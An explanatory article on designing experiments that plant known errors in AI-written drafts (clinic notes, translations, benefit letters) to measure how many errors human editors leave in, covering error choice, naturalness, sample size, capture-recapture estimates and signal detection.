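# Designing experiments that plant errors in AI drafts to test human editors

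## What is an error-seeding experiment, and what can it measure?

An error-seeding experiment tests how well people check text that an AI system has written. The experimenter puts known errors into an AI draft, asks people to edit it into a finished document, and counts the errors that remain. Software engineers have long done the same with program code, planting bugs to find out how many their testers catch. Experimenters do this with documents because the main safeguard against a wrong draft is the person who reads it before it goes out, and it is hard to tell from ordinary records whether that person catches the errors. For example, doctors sign visit notes that software drafted from a recording of the appointment, and translators spend much of their time revising machine translations.

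### What a low edit rate means

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis tried an AI scribe, a program that listens to a clinic visit and drafts the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports editing figures for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%.

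The figures don't show whether the physician with the 1.9% edit rate received good drafts or checked them badly. Taylor and colleagues use the edit rate both as a secondary indicator of note quality and to monitor changes in physicians' vigilance (strictly, sustained attention to rare events over a long task). A fall in the rate could therefore mean better software or less careful doctors.

Suppose a draft contains *E* errors and the editor corrects a share *c* of them. Someone who compares the draft with the final text can see at most *c* × *E* corrections. That number isn't enough to work out *c*, because *E* is also unknown. Two corrections could mean that the editor fixed both of two errors, or two out of ten.

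Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) describe the same ambiguity in hospitals in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. Minimal editing may mean that the model is accurate or that its output wasn't checked carefully enough. They add that the human version isn't a safe reference either. They cite a study of AI systems that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and staff.

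Examining the edits more closely is of limited help. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 1,804 word-level changes in 200 notes and found that most concerned clinical content such as tests, symptoms and medication. But they did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, and they could not tell from the text why a clinician had made a given change. People may also edit a text less for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts without knowing who had written them, and changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts than in the human-written ones.

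Asking people how carefully they check AI drafts does not establish whether they check carefully enough. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average. They may have sensibly judged the remaining 30% low-risk, or they may have been complacent, and the paper acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish the two.

Another problem is that the size of an edit has little to do with its importance. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 novices edited AI-written audio descriptions, which describe for blind viewers what is on screen. One draft, for an origami video, gave the turn of the paper as 45 degrees when the video showed 90. Only one of 13 editors made the correction, which changes a single number. On the researchers' measure of who contributed what, 93% of the better AI drafts survived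 editing. Fixing every wrong angle would barely have changed that figure.

### Why plant errors at all?

The wrong angle was a natural error, one that the AI system made by itself. Do and colleagues had compared the draft with the video, so they could count how many editors missed the error. In principle, an experimenter could do this for every error in every draft without planting any.

Good drafts contain too few errors to measure reliably how often editors miss them. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) audited 50 AI-drafted discharge notes and found six omissions and one fabrication, a note recording a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited that draft, and five removed the false statement. The observed miss rate for fabrications is therefore one in six, but it is based on a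 single error, and its 95% confidence interval (treating the physicians as independent) runs from under 1% to about 64%, which is too wide to tell us much.

Experimenters who plant errors know how many they planted, so they can measure what share of them a checker catches. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, and without the planting, nobody relying on those systems would have known about them. Human checkers may also have trouble with omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify because the reader has to recognise what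 is absent.

Litvak also notes that the count leaves out false alarms, which are correct passages that a checker wrongly treats as errors. A checker who objected to every sentence would therefore score 100 out of 100. No one knows how closely the planted errors resemble the ones in real papers. The known denominator includes only the planted errors, so applying the result to natural errors requires assuming that people find both kinds about equally hard to spot.

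### One experiment from source text to score

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, planted errors in machine translations and gave them to professional translators to edit. They mainly wanted to test whether highlighting suspect words helps, and used the planted errors to check the translators' thoroughness, but the steps are easy to follow.

The source texts were English medical abstracts and social media posts. One abstract contained the words "No significant differences were found with respect to principal diagnoses", and the machine-translated Dutch draft correctly had *geen significante verschillen*. The researchers then deleted *geen* ("no"), so the Dutch sentence meant that there were significant differences. It still reads well, and an editor who doesn't check the English has little reason to question it.

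They planted 13 errors of this sort in both the Dutch and the Italian drafts, including swapped numbers, wrong acronyms and verbs replaced with their opposites. Twenty-four translators edited the main set of texts. Six of them, three per language, worked without highlights, the condition closest to ordinary editing.

The researchers scored the result by checking each planted error by hand in every finished translation. Three of the six translators had edited the sentence with the missing "no". All six had dealt with a spurious addition in another text, but none had changed any of three wrong acronyms in a single document. With thirteen errors and six translators, there were 78 chances to intervene, and the translators took 34 of them (44%). The retention rate, which is the share of the draft's errors still present in the final text, was therefore about 56%, if every edit repaired the error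 it touched. Translators who saw highlights edited more of the planted errors, between 60% and 63%.

The same experiment shows that the amount of text editors change is a poor guide to the number of errors they remove. Without highlights, the Italian translators changed 5% of the characters and the Dutch translators 14%, so by edit rate alone the Dutch group looks nearly three times as thorough. Sarti and colleagues also had other translators mark the errors in a sample of the texts. In Italian, major errors fell from 55 in the raw machine output to an average of 19 after editing. In Dutch, they fell from 39 to 24. The Italian group therefore removed more major errors while changing less text. With only three translators per language, and different people marking each language, these results don't support a claim about Italian and Dutch translators in general.

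### Noticing an error, correcting it and leaving it in

A finished text shows whether an error is still there, but not how it survived or disappeared. An editor may notice a wrong figure and correct it, replace it with another wrong figure, or leave it in because it seems trivial or because she trusts the software more than her own judgment. She may also remove an error she never noticed by deleting the whole paragraph for being too long.

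The retention rate is usually what matters to the person who receives the document. Anyone trying to improve the checking also needs to know whether editors failed to see an error or saw it and failed to act, and a study can easily measure one of these while seeming to measure the other. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted factual or logical inconsistencies. The participants rated how ready each output was and wrote feedback on any problems, with a possible bonus for good feedback. They did not edit anything, so the experiment can measure whether people noticed a problem and bothered to report it, but its results cannot stand in for a retention rate.

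One common explanation for why editors leave errors in is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. On the 12 suggestions that the experimenters had deliberately made wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. A retention rate alone is weaker evidence of automation bias, because an editor may leave in a mistake that she would have made without any machine.

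### Three questions that need different designs

People who commission these experiments usually want to know how often editors miss errors, how much harm the errors do, and whether editing an AI draft is better than writing the document from scratch. An invented example helps to distinguish these three questions.

In an invented example, caseworkers at a benefits office write letters telling people whether they will receive a benefit, how much, from what date and how to appeal. Each letter has to follow from a case file of application forms, payslips and rent agreements. The experiment has several arms (groups working under different conditions). Each arm has 60 caseworkers, who each finish ten letters from the same ten case files, making 600 letters per arm. One arm edits AI drafts with planted errors, such as monthly earnings of 1,420 when the payslip shows 1,240. The clean-draft arm edits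 the same drafts without the planted errors. The from-scratch arm gets the case files but no draft.

To learn how often caseworkers miss errors, the office needs only the arm with planted errors. It counts the planted errors left in the finished letters and divides by the number planted. To learn whether a warning or a highlighting tool helps, it adds another arm in which caseworkers edit the same seeded drafts with the warning or the tool.

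Harm is a different matter, because a retention rate treats a misspelt street name and a wrong appeal deadline as equals. The office has to rate severity, meaning how much harm an error would do if it reached the reader of the letter. Taylor and colleagues asked their physicians for such a rating on a scale from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). The office also needs to know the prevalence of errors, the share of real drafts that contain at least one. For any one kind of error, the expected harm per letter is roughly

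prevalence × retention rate × severity,

with prevalence here meaning the share of drafts that contain that kind of error. The experiment supplies only the middle term. The experimenter chose how many errors to plant, so prevalence has to come from an audit of unaltered drafts, preferably by someone other than the usual editor. Taylor and colleagues found an error of severity 4 or 5 in 5.3% of the notes they assessed, but the physicians were assessing drafts of their own visits, and any error they overlooked is missing from that figure.

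Planted errors can affect how a caseworker edits the rest of a letter. After finding one, she may become suspicious and check everything else twice, or she may spend her time on it and miss a natural error two lines down. Comparing the finished letters from the clean-draft arm with those from the planted-error arm measures the total effect of the planted errors, including these side effects.

To test whether editing AI drafts works better than writing from scratch, an experiment needs a from-scratch arm, which should be compared with the clean-draft arm. The clean drafts have no planted errors but still contain any errors the AI system made itself. Comparing the from-scratch arm with the seeded drafts would count the experimenter's errors against the AI system. People also make mistakes when they write unaided. Song and colleagues looked at cases where the AI draft left something out and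 checked the notes their six physicians had written without AI. In 21 of 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item.

Wrong AI suggestions can do damage even when people are better off with the AI overall. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the closest real study to the invented one. In it, 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food benefits. Thirty-one worked unaided, and 94 saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had deliberately set to be right or wrong. On easy questions, where unaided caseworkers scored 75%, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Yet even the caseworkers with the worst chatbots, whose suggestions were right only 53% to 73% of the time, scored 57% overall, against 49% for those with no chatbot. The caseworkers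 were choosing answers from a list, though, and only an editing experiment could measure how many of the same errors they would have left in a letter.

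## Which errors should be planted, and must they look real?

The result of an error-seeding experiment depends heavily on which errors the experimenter plants. In a trial by Schroter and colleagues, whose abstract Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, 607 peer reviewers for the British Medical Journal read papers containing nine major and five minor planted errors of method. In the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. But over 60% of them found the biased randomisation error. If the researchers had planted only errors that easy to find, the detection rate would have been about twice as high.

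For each planted error, the benefits office in the earlier example has to decide whether to falsify something or leave something out, how harmful the error should be, where in the letter to put it, and what a caseworker would need to catch it. It also has to decide who or what writes the errors.

### False statements and omissions

A caseworker who reads that a claimant earned 1,420 can look for the payslip, but if the letter leaves out the right to appeal, nothing on the page shows her that it is missing.

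The evidence suggests that people find omissions harder to spot. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s) and statistical analyses of randomised trials* cites an earlier study in which peer reviewers often spotted important gaps in reports of randomised trials but missed more omissions than they detected.

In Litvak's benchmark, which tested AI reviewing systems and involved no human checkers, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported every measure, and no system flagged either omission. The AI models had immediately caught an earlier set of planted errors, so Litvak made the errors harder, partly by deleting text such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main outcome.

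Making errors harder until the models miss some is reasonable when the aim is to rank the models, because a test that every model passes can't separate them. It would be a mistake in an experiment meant to estimate how often editors miss errors, because an experimenter who keeps replacing the errors that editors catch can produce almost any retention rate. Experimenters should use a pilot to remove broken errors, such as a "wrong" date that turns out to be right, and should keep the easy ones.

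Omissions also need a standard, since every document leaves out most of what it could include. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether the draft lacked anything they would have included if they had written the note without AI. That works for a physician judging her own note, but two careful physicians could disagree about the same draft. An experimenter is safer deleting something that a written rule requires. If the office's rules say that every refusal must state the appeal deadline, a letter without the deadline is wrong regardless of what the caseworker prefers. The experimenter should also check the surrounding sentences for signs of the deletion. If the date has been deleted but the next paragraph still begins "After this date", the caseworker can see that something is missing.

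### What the editor needs in order to catch the error

Some planted errors contradict another sentence in the same draft. Others contradict the supplied sources or a rule the editor is supposed to know. Some can't be caught with the materials provided. For example, if a letter misreports a phone call that no one recorded, a caseworker who leaves the mistake in hasn't been careless.

Access to sources can affect how many planted errors reviewers catch. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and ran the papers through twelve AI reviewing systems (again, not people). Some of the errors misrepresented a cited paper. In astrophysics, the one system that always retrieved and read the cited papers caught 46.7% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, it caught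 53.3%, but three other systems caught between 57.8% and 60%, apparently because the underlying models had already learned more of that literature. A planted error can therefore test source-checking in some reviewers and memory in others. The same could happen with caseworkers, some of whom know the benefit rules by heart.

The simplest precaution is to write down, for each planted error, the exact passage in the sources that proves it wrong. An error with no such passage shouldn't count towards a retention rate meant to measure whether editors check drafts against the sources.

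The experimenter should also check whether the draft itself gives the error away. If the claimant's earnings appear twice in the letter and the experimenter changes only one figure, a caseworker can spot the mismatch without opening the case file. AI systems may well make mistakes like this, so planting one is fine, but it tests proofreading. To test whether caseworkers consult the payslip, the experimenter has to change both figures. The missing "no" in the Dutch translation was a test of this stricter kind.

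Clinic notes pose a particular problem because the physician who normally checks the note was at the visit. One draft that physicians assessed for Taylor and colleagues listed an anxiety medication as the patient's when the patient's spouse took it. The physician from the visit may remember whose medication it was, but a stranger editing the note in a laboratory would have to search a recording or transcript to find out.

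### Three meanings of severity

Taylor and colleagues used a 0-to-5 harm scale to rate errors. A note that reported electrocardiogram results as echocardiogram results scored 2. A false statement that the patient was on methadone scored 3, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes scored 4. One of the errors that scored 5 was the draft's omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. Each rating came from a single physician, and Taylor and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective. An experimenter can do somewhat better by asking several people who won't edit the drafts to rate every planted error in advance.

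Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, measured an error's severity by its distance from a scientific paper's main claims. They had first chosen sentences at random and asked a language model to turn the passage around each one into a contradiction. Some of these contradicted a claim in the abstract, while others changed a minor implementation detail. To tell these apart, they had a model map each paper as a network connecting its claims, evidence and methods. Distance was the number of links on the shortest path to a main claim, so a main claim itself had distance 0. They then planted one contradiction at each distance, which gave 1,164 contradictions from 257 papers.

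This benchmark tested AI reviewing systems, so its results don't directly show how people would perform. The systems caught fewer contradictions as the distance grew. Teo and colleagues treat this as support for their measure of severity, but it isn't strong support, because authors tend to repeat their main claim in the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion. A contradiction of that claim therefore clashes with more of the paper and would be easier to catch even if distance had nothing to do with importance.

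Zubeldia and colleagues use a third scale, which rates errors as subtle, clear or blatant, mostly according to how conspicuous they are. A subtle numerical error is a discrepancy in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body of the paper, and a blatant one is a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. They warn that the levels are comparable only within one type of error, so a "subtle" citation error may be much harder to find than a "subtle" numerical one.

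An error's harm can easily differ from its conspicuousness. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is hard to see and could kill someone, while a garbled street name is obvious and usually harmless. If all the harmful errors in an experiment are conspicuous, editors will appear good at catching dangerous errors. The experimenter therefore needs separate ratings of each error's harm and conspicuousness, and needs to plant some harmful errors that are hard to see.

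### Separating the type of error from the document

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the online experiment mentioned earlier, in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. They wanted to know which questions would make people think harder about an AI's plan. All the participants worked through the same five writing tasks in the same order, and three of the tasks contained exactly one error each:

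| Task | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Analysis of product reviews | An incorrect step in the plan |
| Persuasive essay | None |
| Restructuring of council minutes | A missing step |
| News summary | Irrelevant extra steps |

The researchers told GPT-4o which type of error to put in each plan and inspected the results by hand. The model then wrote a draft that followed the faulty plan, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

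The accuracy of people's feedback differed significantly between every pair of tasks. Each type of error appeared in only one task, so these differences don't show whether some types are harder to notice than others. The incorrect step came with 971 words of product reviews and the irrelevant steps came with a 465-word news article, so the difference in accuracy could be due to the error, the material, its length or the participants' tiredness by the fifth task. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claims about error types. The design was adequate for their question, because all the groups they compared saw the same errors in the same tasks.

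Comparing types of error may require several versions of each document. Zubeldia and colleagues made three faulty copies of each paper. Each copy contained one error of each of four types, and each type appeared at a different one of three levels of severity in each copy, except in one paper that had too few equations for the mathematical errors. They split the twelve errors across three copies to keep the number in each closer to that of a real paper.

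The benefits office could do the same with its letters. One version of a letter would give the wrong earnings, another would leave out the appeal deadline, and a third would give the wrong start date. Each caseworker would see only one version of a given letter, and the office would rotate the versions among caseworkers. It could also put the paragraph with the wrong figure at the start of some letters and at the end of others. Otherwise it can't tell whether caseworkers miss a type of error because it is hard to see or because it always comes last.

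Errors of the same kind shouldn't be bunched together either. The three wrong acronyms in the translation experiment were all in one document. A translator who doesn't check acronyms will miss all three, so they test little more than a single wrong acronym would.

### Using an audit to choose the mix

Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly over the categories in a list of 62 kinds of error, because nobody knows how common each kind is in real psychology papers. An organisation that uses an AI system can find out which errors the system makes in its drafts. In Taylor and colleagues' study of one AI scribe, physicians assessed 356 draft notes and reported 142 problems, counting each type at most once per note. The table shows how an experimenter could use these figures to divide 20 planted errors among the types.

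| Type of error | Notes with this error | Of these, severity 4 or 5 | Planted errors out of 20, matching all problems | Planted errors out of 20, matching severity 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Hallucination (information that nobody discussed) | 41 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Accidental inclusion (real information, wrongly included or attributed) | 33 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Bias (could lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

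Omissions were the most common problem, but hallucinations were more often serious. An experiment about serious harm would therefore need fewer omissions and more hallucinations than one about errors in general. However, the last column is based on only 23 problems, so a few different ratings would change it.

It may be better to plant equal numbers of each type and weight the results by the natural mix afterwards. This gives a usable retention rate for every type, including the rare ones. If editors fail to correct 70% of omissions and 20% of both hallucinations and accidental inclusions, the simple average is 37%. Weighted by how often each type occurs in the notes (64 omissions, 41 hallucinations and 33 accidental inclusions), the average is 43%. If the next version of the software makes fewer omissions, the office can change the weights without repeating the experiment, provided the errors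 of each type are still about as hard to find.

The weights are only as accurate as the audit. If physicians are more likely to overlook omissions than other errors, the true share of omissions is higher than the 45% in these figures. The mix of error types also doesn't determine how many drafts should contain an error.

### Collecting, writing or generating the errors

The most realistic source of errors is the AI system itself. The benefits office could have its system draft each letter many times, have auditors check the drafts against the case file, and copy the mistakes they find into the drafts for the experiment. This is slow if the system makes few mistakes, since the auditors may have to read fifty letters to find three usable ones. They will also miss some mistakes, so the collection will contain too many of the errors that a careful reader can find.

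*Tricky²* (2026) describes collecting naturally occurring errors in AI-written code as more realistic but infeasible at scale, because records seldom show which code an AI wrote and much of the code is private. An office that runs its own drafting system knows which letters the system wrote and has the files, so it faces neither problem.

Writing errors by hand gives the experimenter the most control. Deleting one word from a Dutch sentence takes a few seconds, and the experimenter knows exactly what changed and why it is wrong. But people may plant the kinds of mistakes that people make instead of those that language models make. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that language models' errors in mathematical reasoning fell into tight, predictable clusters, while human errors were more varied. That comparison covered unintentional errors in mathematics, so its findings may not apply to errors planted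 in letters. Still, a caseworker who invents twenty errors from her own experience may leave out the two or three that the software makes every week, so she should work from a list of errors found in real drafts.

Asking a language model for errors is the quickest method, but it needs the most checking. The instructions in *Tricky²*, which would also suit documents, require the model to add exactly one new error from a fixed list, keep the existing errors, leave the formatting alone, and report where it made the change. Zubeldia and colleagues ran every proposed edit through an automatic check and had the model try again if the edit failed. A program can easily confirm that only one passage has changed, but a person usually has to check whether the new statement is false and whether the sources show that it is. Litvak, who created the errors with an AI model, spot-checked them and admits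 to some unease about not having checked all 100 by hand.

Whatever the method, someone should compare the altered draft with the sources, because a planted error can accidentally correct a natural one. In the experiment summarised in *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, researchers put single errors into 17 independently written programs to make 408 faulty versions, and occasionally the new error corrected an existing one. Similarly, if an AI draft already gives the wrong start date, changing that date could make it right.

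### Testing whether planted errors look natural

In a blind test of naturalness, people see a mixture of planted and natural errors and try to tell which are which. *CORRECT* (2025) reports such a test using records of failures, half natural and half planted, in systems of several AI agents. The expert labellers judged 47.1% of the planted failures and 42.3% of the natural ones to be natural, so they could not tell the two apart.

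Teo and colleagues asked people to rate how naturally 50 of their planted contradictions read. The raters judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, but only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, so it was worth asking about the two separately. In an experiment with AI drafts, it doesn't matter if an error sounds AI-generated, because the rest of the draft sounds that way too. A sentence that doesn't follow from the one before it is a bigger problem, because an editor may stop at the bad join and find the error by luck.

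Planted errors can be rated as highly plausible and still differ from natural ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 83.7% of the AI-made faulty programs for students' work, and on average rated the AI-made programs more plausible than real students' programs (4.27 against 3.78). But the AI-made errors, about two-thirds of which fell into just two categories, were cleaner than the students' errors. The rating scale favoured errors that looked like a single recognisable misconception, and real students' mistakes are often messier.

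Raters look at errors one at a time, so they can't see what is missing from the set. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check for gaps. The researchers collected 100 solutions in which a model had made a multiplication mistake. For each one, they generated 10,000 artificial errors from the point just before the mistake, and nearly always found the model's actual mistake among them. Errors in a letter, unlike those in arithmetic, would have to be matched by kind instead of exactly. The office could set aside some of the natural errors from its audit and check whether its error-writer, human or machine, ever produces similar ones.

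Two errors can also look alike but behave differently. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies* compared planted program faults with a standard collection of real ones, and found that how similar the faults looked in the code did not reflect how similarly they behaved. Depending on the tool that made the planted faults, between 10% and 76% of the real faults had a planted counterpart that behaved similarly. For documents, the behaviour that matters is how often editors catch the error, which can't be measured with raters who have the error pointed out to them.

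### Estimating how many natural errors remain

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to use planted errors to estimate how many real ones a program contained. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits the idea to Harlan D. Mills and compares it to how biologists count animals.

Suppose an experimenter plants 20 errors in a set of drafts that also contain an unknown number of natural errors, *N*. Editors find 15 of the planted errors, or 75%. They also find 30 natural errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, those 30 must be 75% of all the natural errors:

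*N* = 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

There would then be 10 natural errors left. In general, the estimated total of natural errors is the number of natural errors found, multiplied by the number of errors planted and divided by the number of planted errors found.

Now suppose that editors find only half of the natural errors. If they found 30, there were 60 in total, and 30 are still in the documents. That is three times as many as the first estimate, yet the experimenter would have seen the same counts: 20 errors planted, 15 of them found, and 30 natural errors found.

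Chance adds further uncertainty. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. For 15 planted errors caught out of 20, the 95% interval for the catch rate is roughly 51% to 91%, which by itself would put the number of natural errors anywhere between 33 and 59. Planting more errors narrows that range, but the estimate still assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find.

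The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) uses two kinds of fish to explain the assumption that planted errors are as easy to find as natural ones. If you tag 1,000 chub in a lake, you can estimate how many chub it holds from the share of chub caught later that have tags. You can't use the tagged chub to estimate the number of trout unless trout are equally easy to catch. In this analogy, planted errors are the chub and natural errors are the trout. The chapter adds that software testers can't solve this problem by tagging trout, because they can't forget a real fault once they have found it.

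An editing experiment can partly avoid this problem, because a natural error that an auditor has found is still new to the next editor. The benefits office can plant both errors collected from its own system and errors invented for the experiment in the same set of drafts, then compare how often caseworkers catch each kind. If they catch 75% of the invented errors and 50% of the collected ones, the office knows roughly how far the invented errors exaggerate the caseworkers' performance. The comparison leaves out errors that the auditors also missed, so the true gap could be larger.

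There is little evidence on how much planted and natural errors usually differ in difficulty. In the experiment with 408 programs, both kinds ranged from easy to very hard. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* treats this as support for the view that they are about equally difficult overall. However, the experiment measured difficulty by how long a program ran before it failed, and no one had to find the errors by reading.

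Teo and colleagues' best AI reviewer caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions of a main claim. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it raised a similar problem in only 26% of cases. The withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics and the planted errors were in AI papers, so the difference isn't all due to the planting. But it suggests that a catch rate for planted errors is more likely to overestimate the catch rate for real errors than to underestimate it.

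Planted errors need to be about as hard to find as natural ones, which takes more than looking natural. How close the match must be depends on the purpose of the experiment. An office that wants to know how many wrong letters reach claimants needs a close match. If it only wants to know whether a warning helps, it can tolerate somewhat artificial errors, because caseworkers with and without the warning face the same ones. Even then, artificial errors can favour one method over another. For instance, a tool that highlights odd wording would do well on clumsily planted errors but might not help with a fluent sentence that contains the wrong date.

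## How many errors should be planted?

Suppose the benefits office gives each of its 60 caseworkers ten letters to edit. It could plant one error in each of two letters, or one in each of the ten. Planting ten errors per caseworker gives a more precise retention rate. But a caseworker who finds a mistake becomes suspicious of the next letter, while one who gets a run of good letters may come to trust the software. If every letter contains a mistake, the office may be precisely measuring behaviour that its own experiment caused.

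The office therefore has to decide how many errors to plant in a faulty letter, what share of the letters should be faulty, and in what order the caseworkers see them.

### How much precision extra errors buy

If 60 caseworkers each meet two planted errors, there are 120 chances to miss one. These don't count as 120 independent results, because a careful caseworker tends to catch both errors and a careless one tends to miss both. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such similarity increases the variance of an estimate:

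design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of errors per caseworker, and *ρ* is the within-person correlation. It is 0 if two results from the same person are no more alike than two from different people, and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose *ρ* is 0.2 and caseworkers leave in half the errors. With two errors each, the design effect is 1.2, so the 120 results give as much precision as 100 independent ones. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points either way. With ten errors each, the margin is about 7 points.

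| Errors per caseworker | Total results | Design effect | Equivalent independent results | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.0 | 60 | ±12.7 |
| 2 | 120 | 1.2 | 100 | ±9.8 |
| 4 | 240 | 1.6 | 150 | ±8.0 |
| 10 | 600 | 2.8 | 214 | ±6.7 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 4.8 | 250 | ±6.2 |

Planting ten errors per caseworker instead of two narrows the margin by only three points. With 60 caseworkers, the margin can't fall below 5.7 points, however many errors the office plants. Recruiting another 60 caseworkers and giving everyone two errors would bring it to 6.9 points, almost as narrow as with ten errors each. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, though, and the office should check it in a pilot. If it were 0.05, extra errors would help more, and ten each would give a margin of 4.8 points.

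The retention rate depends on which errors are planted as well as on who is tested, because some errors are harder to catch than others. If all 60 caseworkers get the same two errors, the margin of 10 points applies only to those two, and a different pair might give a very different rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in work-sample tests, where a person's score depends heavily on which tasks she gets. The office can avoid most of this problem by preparing 20 errors and giving each caseworker a different pair, so that six people see each error.

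Comparing individual caseworkers is another matter, and it does take many errors per person. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for how the reliability of a score (the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people) grows with the length of a test. If one error has a reliability of *ρ*, then *k* similar errors have a reliability of

*kρ* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* at 0.2, a score based on two errors has a reliability of 0.33, so most of the variation in scores is noise. With ten errors, reliability rises to 0.71. An office deciding which editors need training should therefore plant many more errors than one that wants only an average across editors.

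Experimenters should plant more errors than they need, because some may turn out to be unusable. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 experts an AI system's scores for teaching videos, with a written reason for each score, and altered 34 of the 120 scores. They later excluded eight of the 34, because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. At that rate, an experimenter who needs ten usable errors should plant about 13.

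Some experimenters plant errors at a high rate. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 consecutive reports, a rate of 14.6%. The researchers used a higher rate in their test sets so that they could compare AI models and human readers without needing a huge number of reports. They warn that the results describe "stress-tested detection capability". A high error rate is sensible for ranking readers, provided that it affects them all in about the same way, but it's a poor choice for estimating how many errors a reader misses in ordinary work.

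### Separating ability from caution

A caseworker may miss more errors because she has become worse at telling wrong statements from right ones, or because she now wants stronger evidence before she changes anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. It needs two numbers. The hit rate *H* is the share of errors she corrects, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct statements she wrongly changes. Peh and colleagues apply the standard formulas to checking AI drafts:

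sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. Sensitivity measures how well the editor tells errors from correct statements. The criterion measures how much evidence she wants before intervening, and a higher value means she intervenes less.

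Take a caseworker who corrects 80% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct statements. Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.64, which comes to 2.49 before rounding, and her criterion is 0.40. Now suppose that she becomes more trusting and her criterion rises to 1.0, while her sensitivity stays the same:

*z*(*H*) = *d′*/2 − *c* = 1.24 − 1.00 = 0.24, so *H* is about 60%

*z*(*F*) = −*d′*/2 − *c* = −1.24 − 1.00 = −2.24, so *F* is about 1%

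Her retention rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, although she can recognise errors as well as before. If planting errors in every letter had the opposite effect and moved her criterion from 1.0 to 0.4, the office would underestimate her usual retention rate by 20 points, having narrowed the margin by only three points.

A high criterion isn't necessarily a fault. Peh and colleagues also give the threshold that produces the best results on average:

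*β* = (share of statements that are correct ÷ share that are wrong) × (stakes for correct statements ÷ stakes for errors)

The stakes are the value of handling a statement properly plus the harm of mishandling it. In the usual version of the theory, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of *β*, divided by *d′*. If 10% of the statements are wrong and the stakes are equal, *β* is 9 and our caseworker's best criterion is 0.88, at which she catches only 64% of the errors. If the stakes for errors are nine times as high, *β* is 1 and her best criterion is 0, at which she catches 89% but raises more false alarms. So a caseworker who intervenes less when errors are rare may be responding sensibly, though whether she intervenes too little depends on how much harm the errors do.

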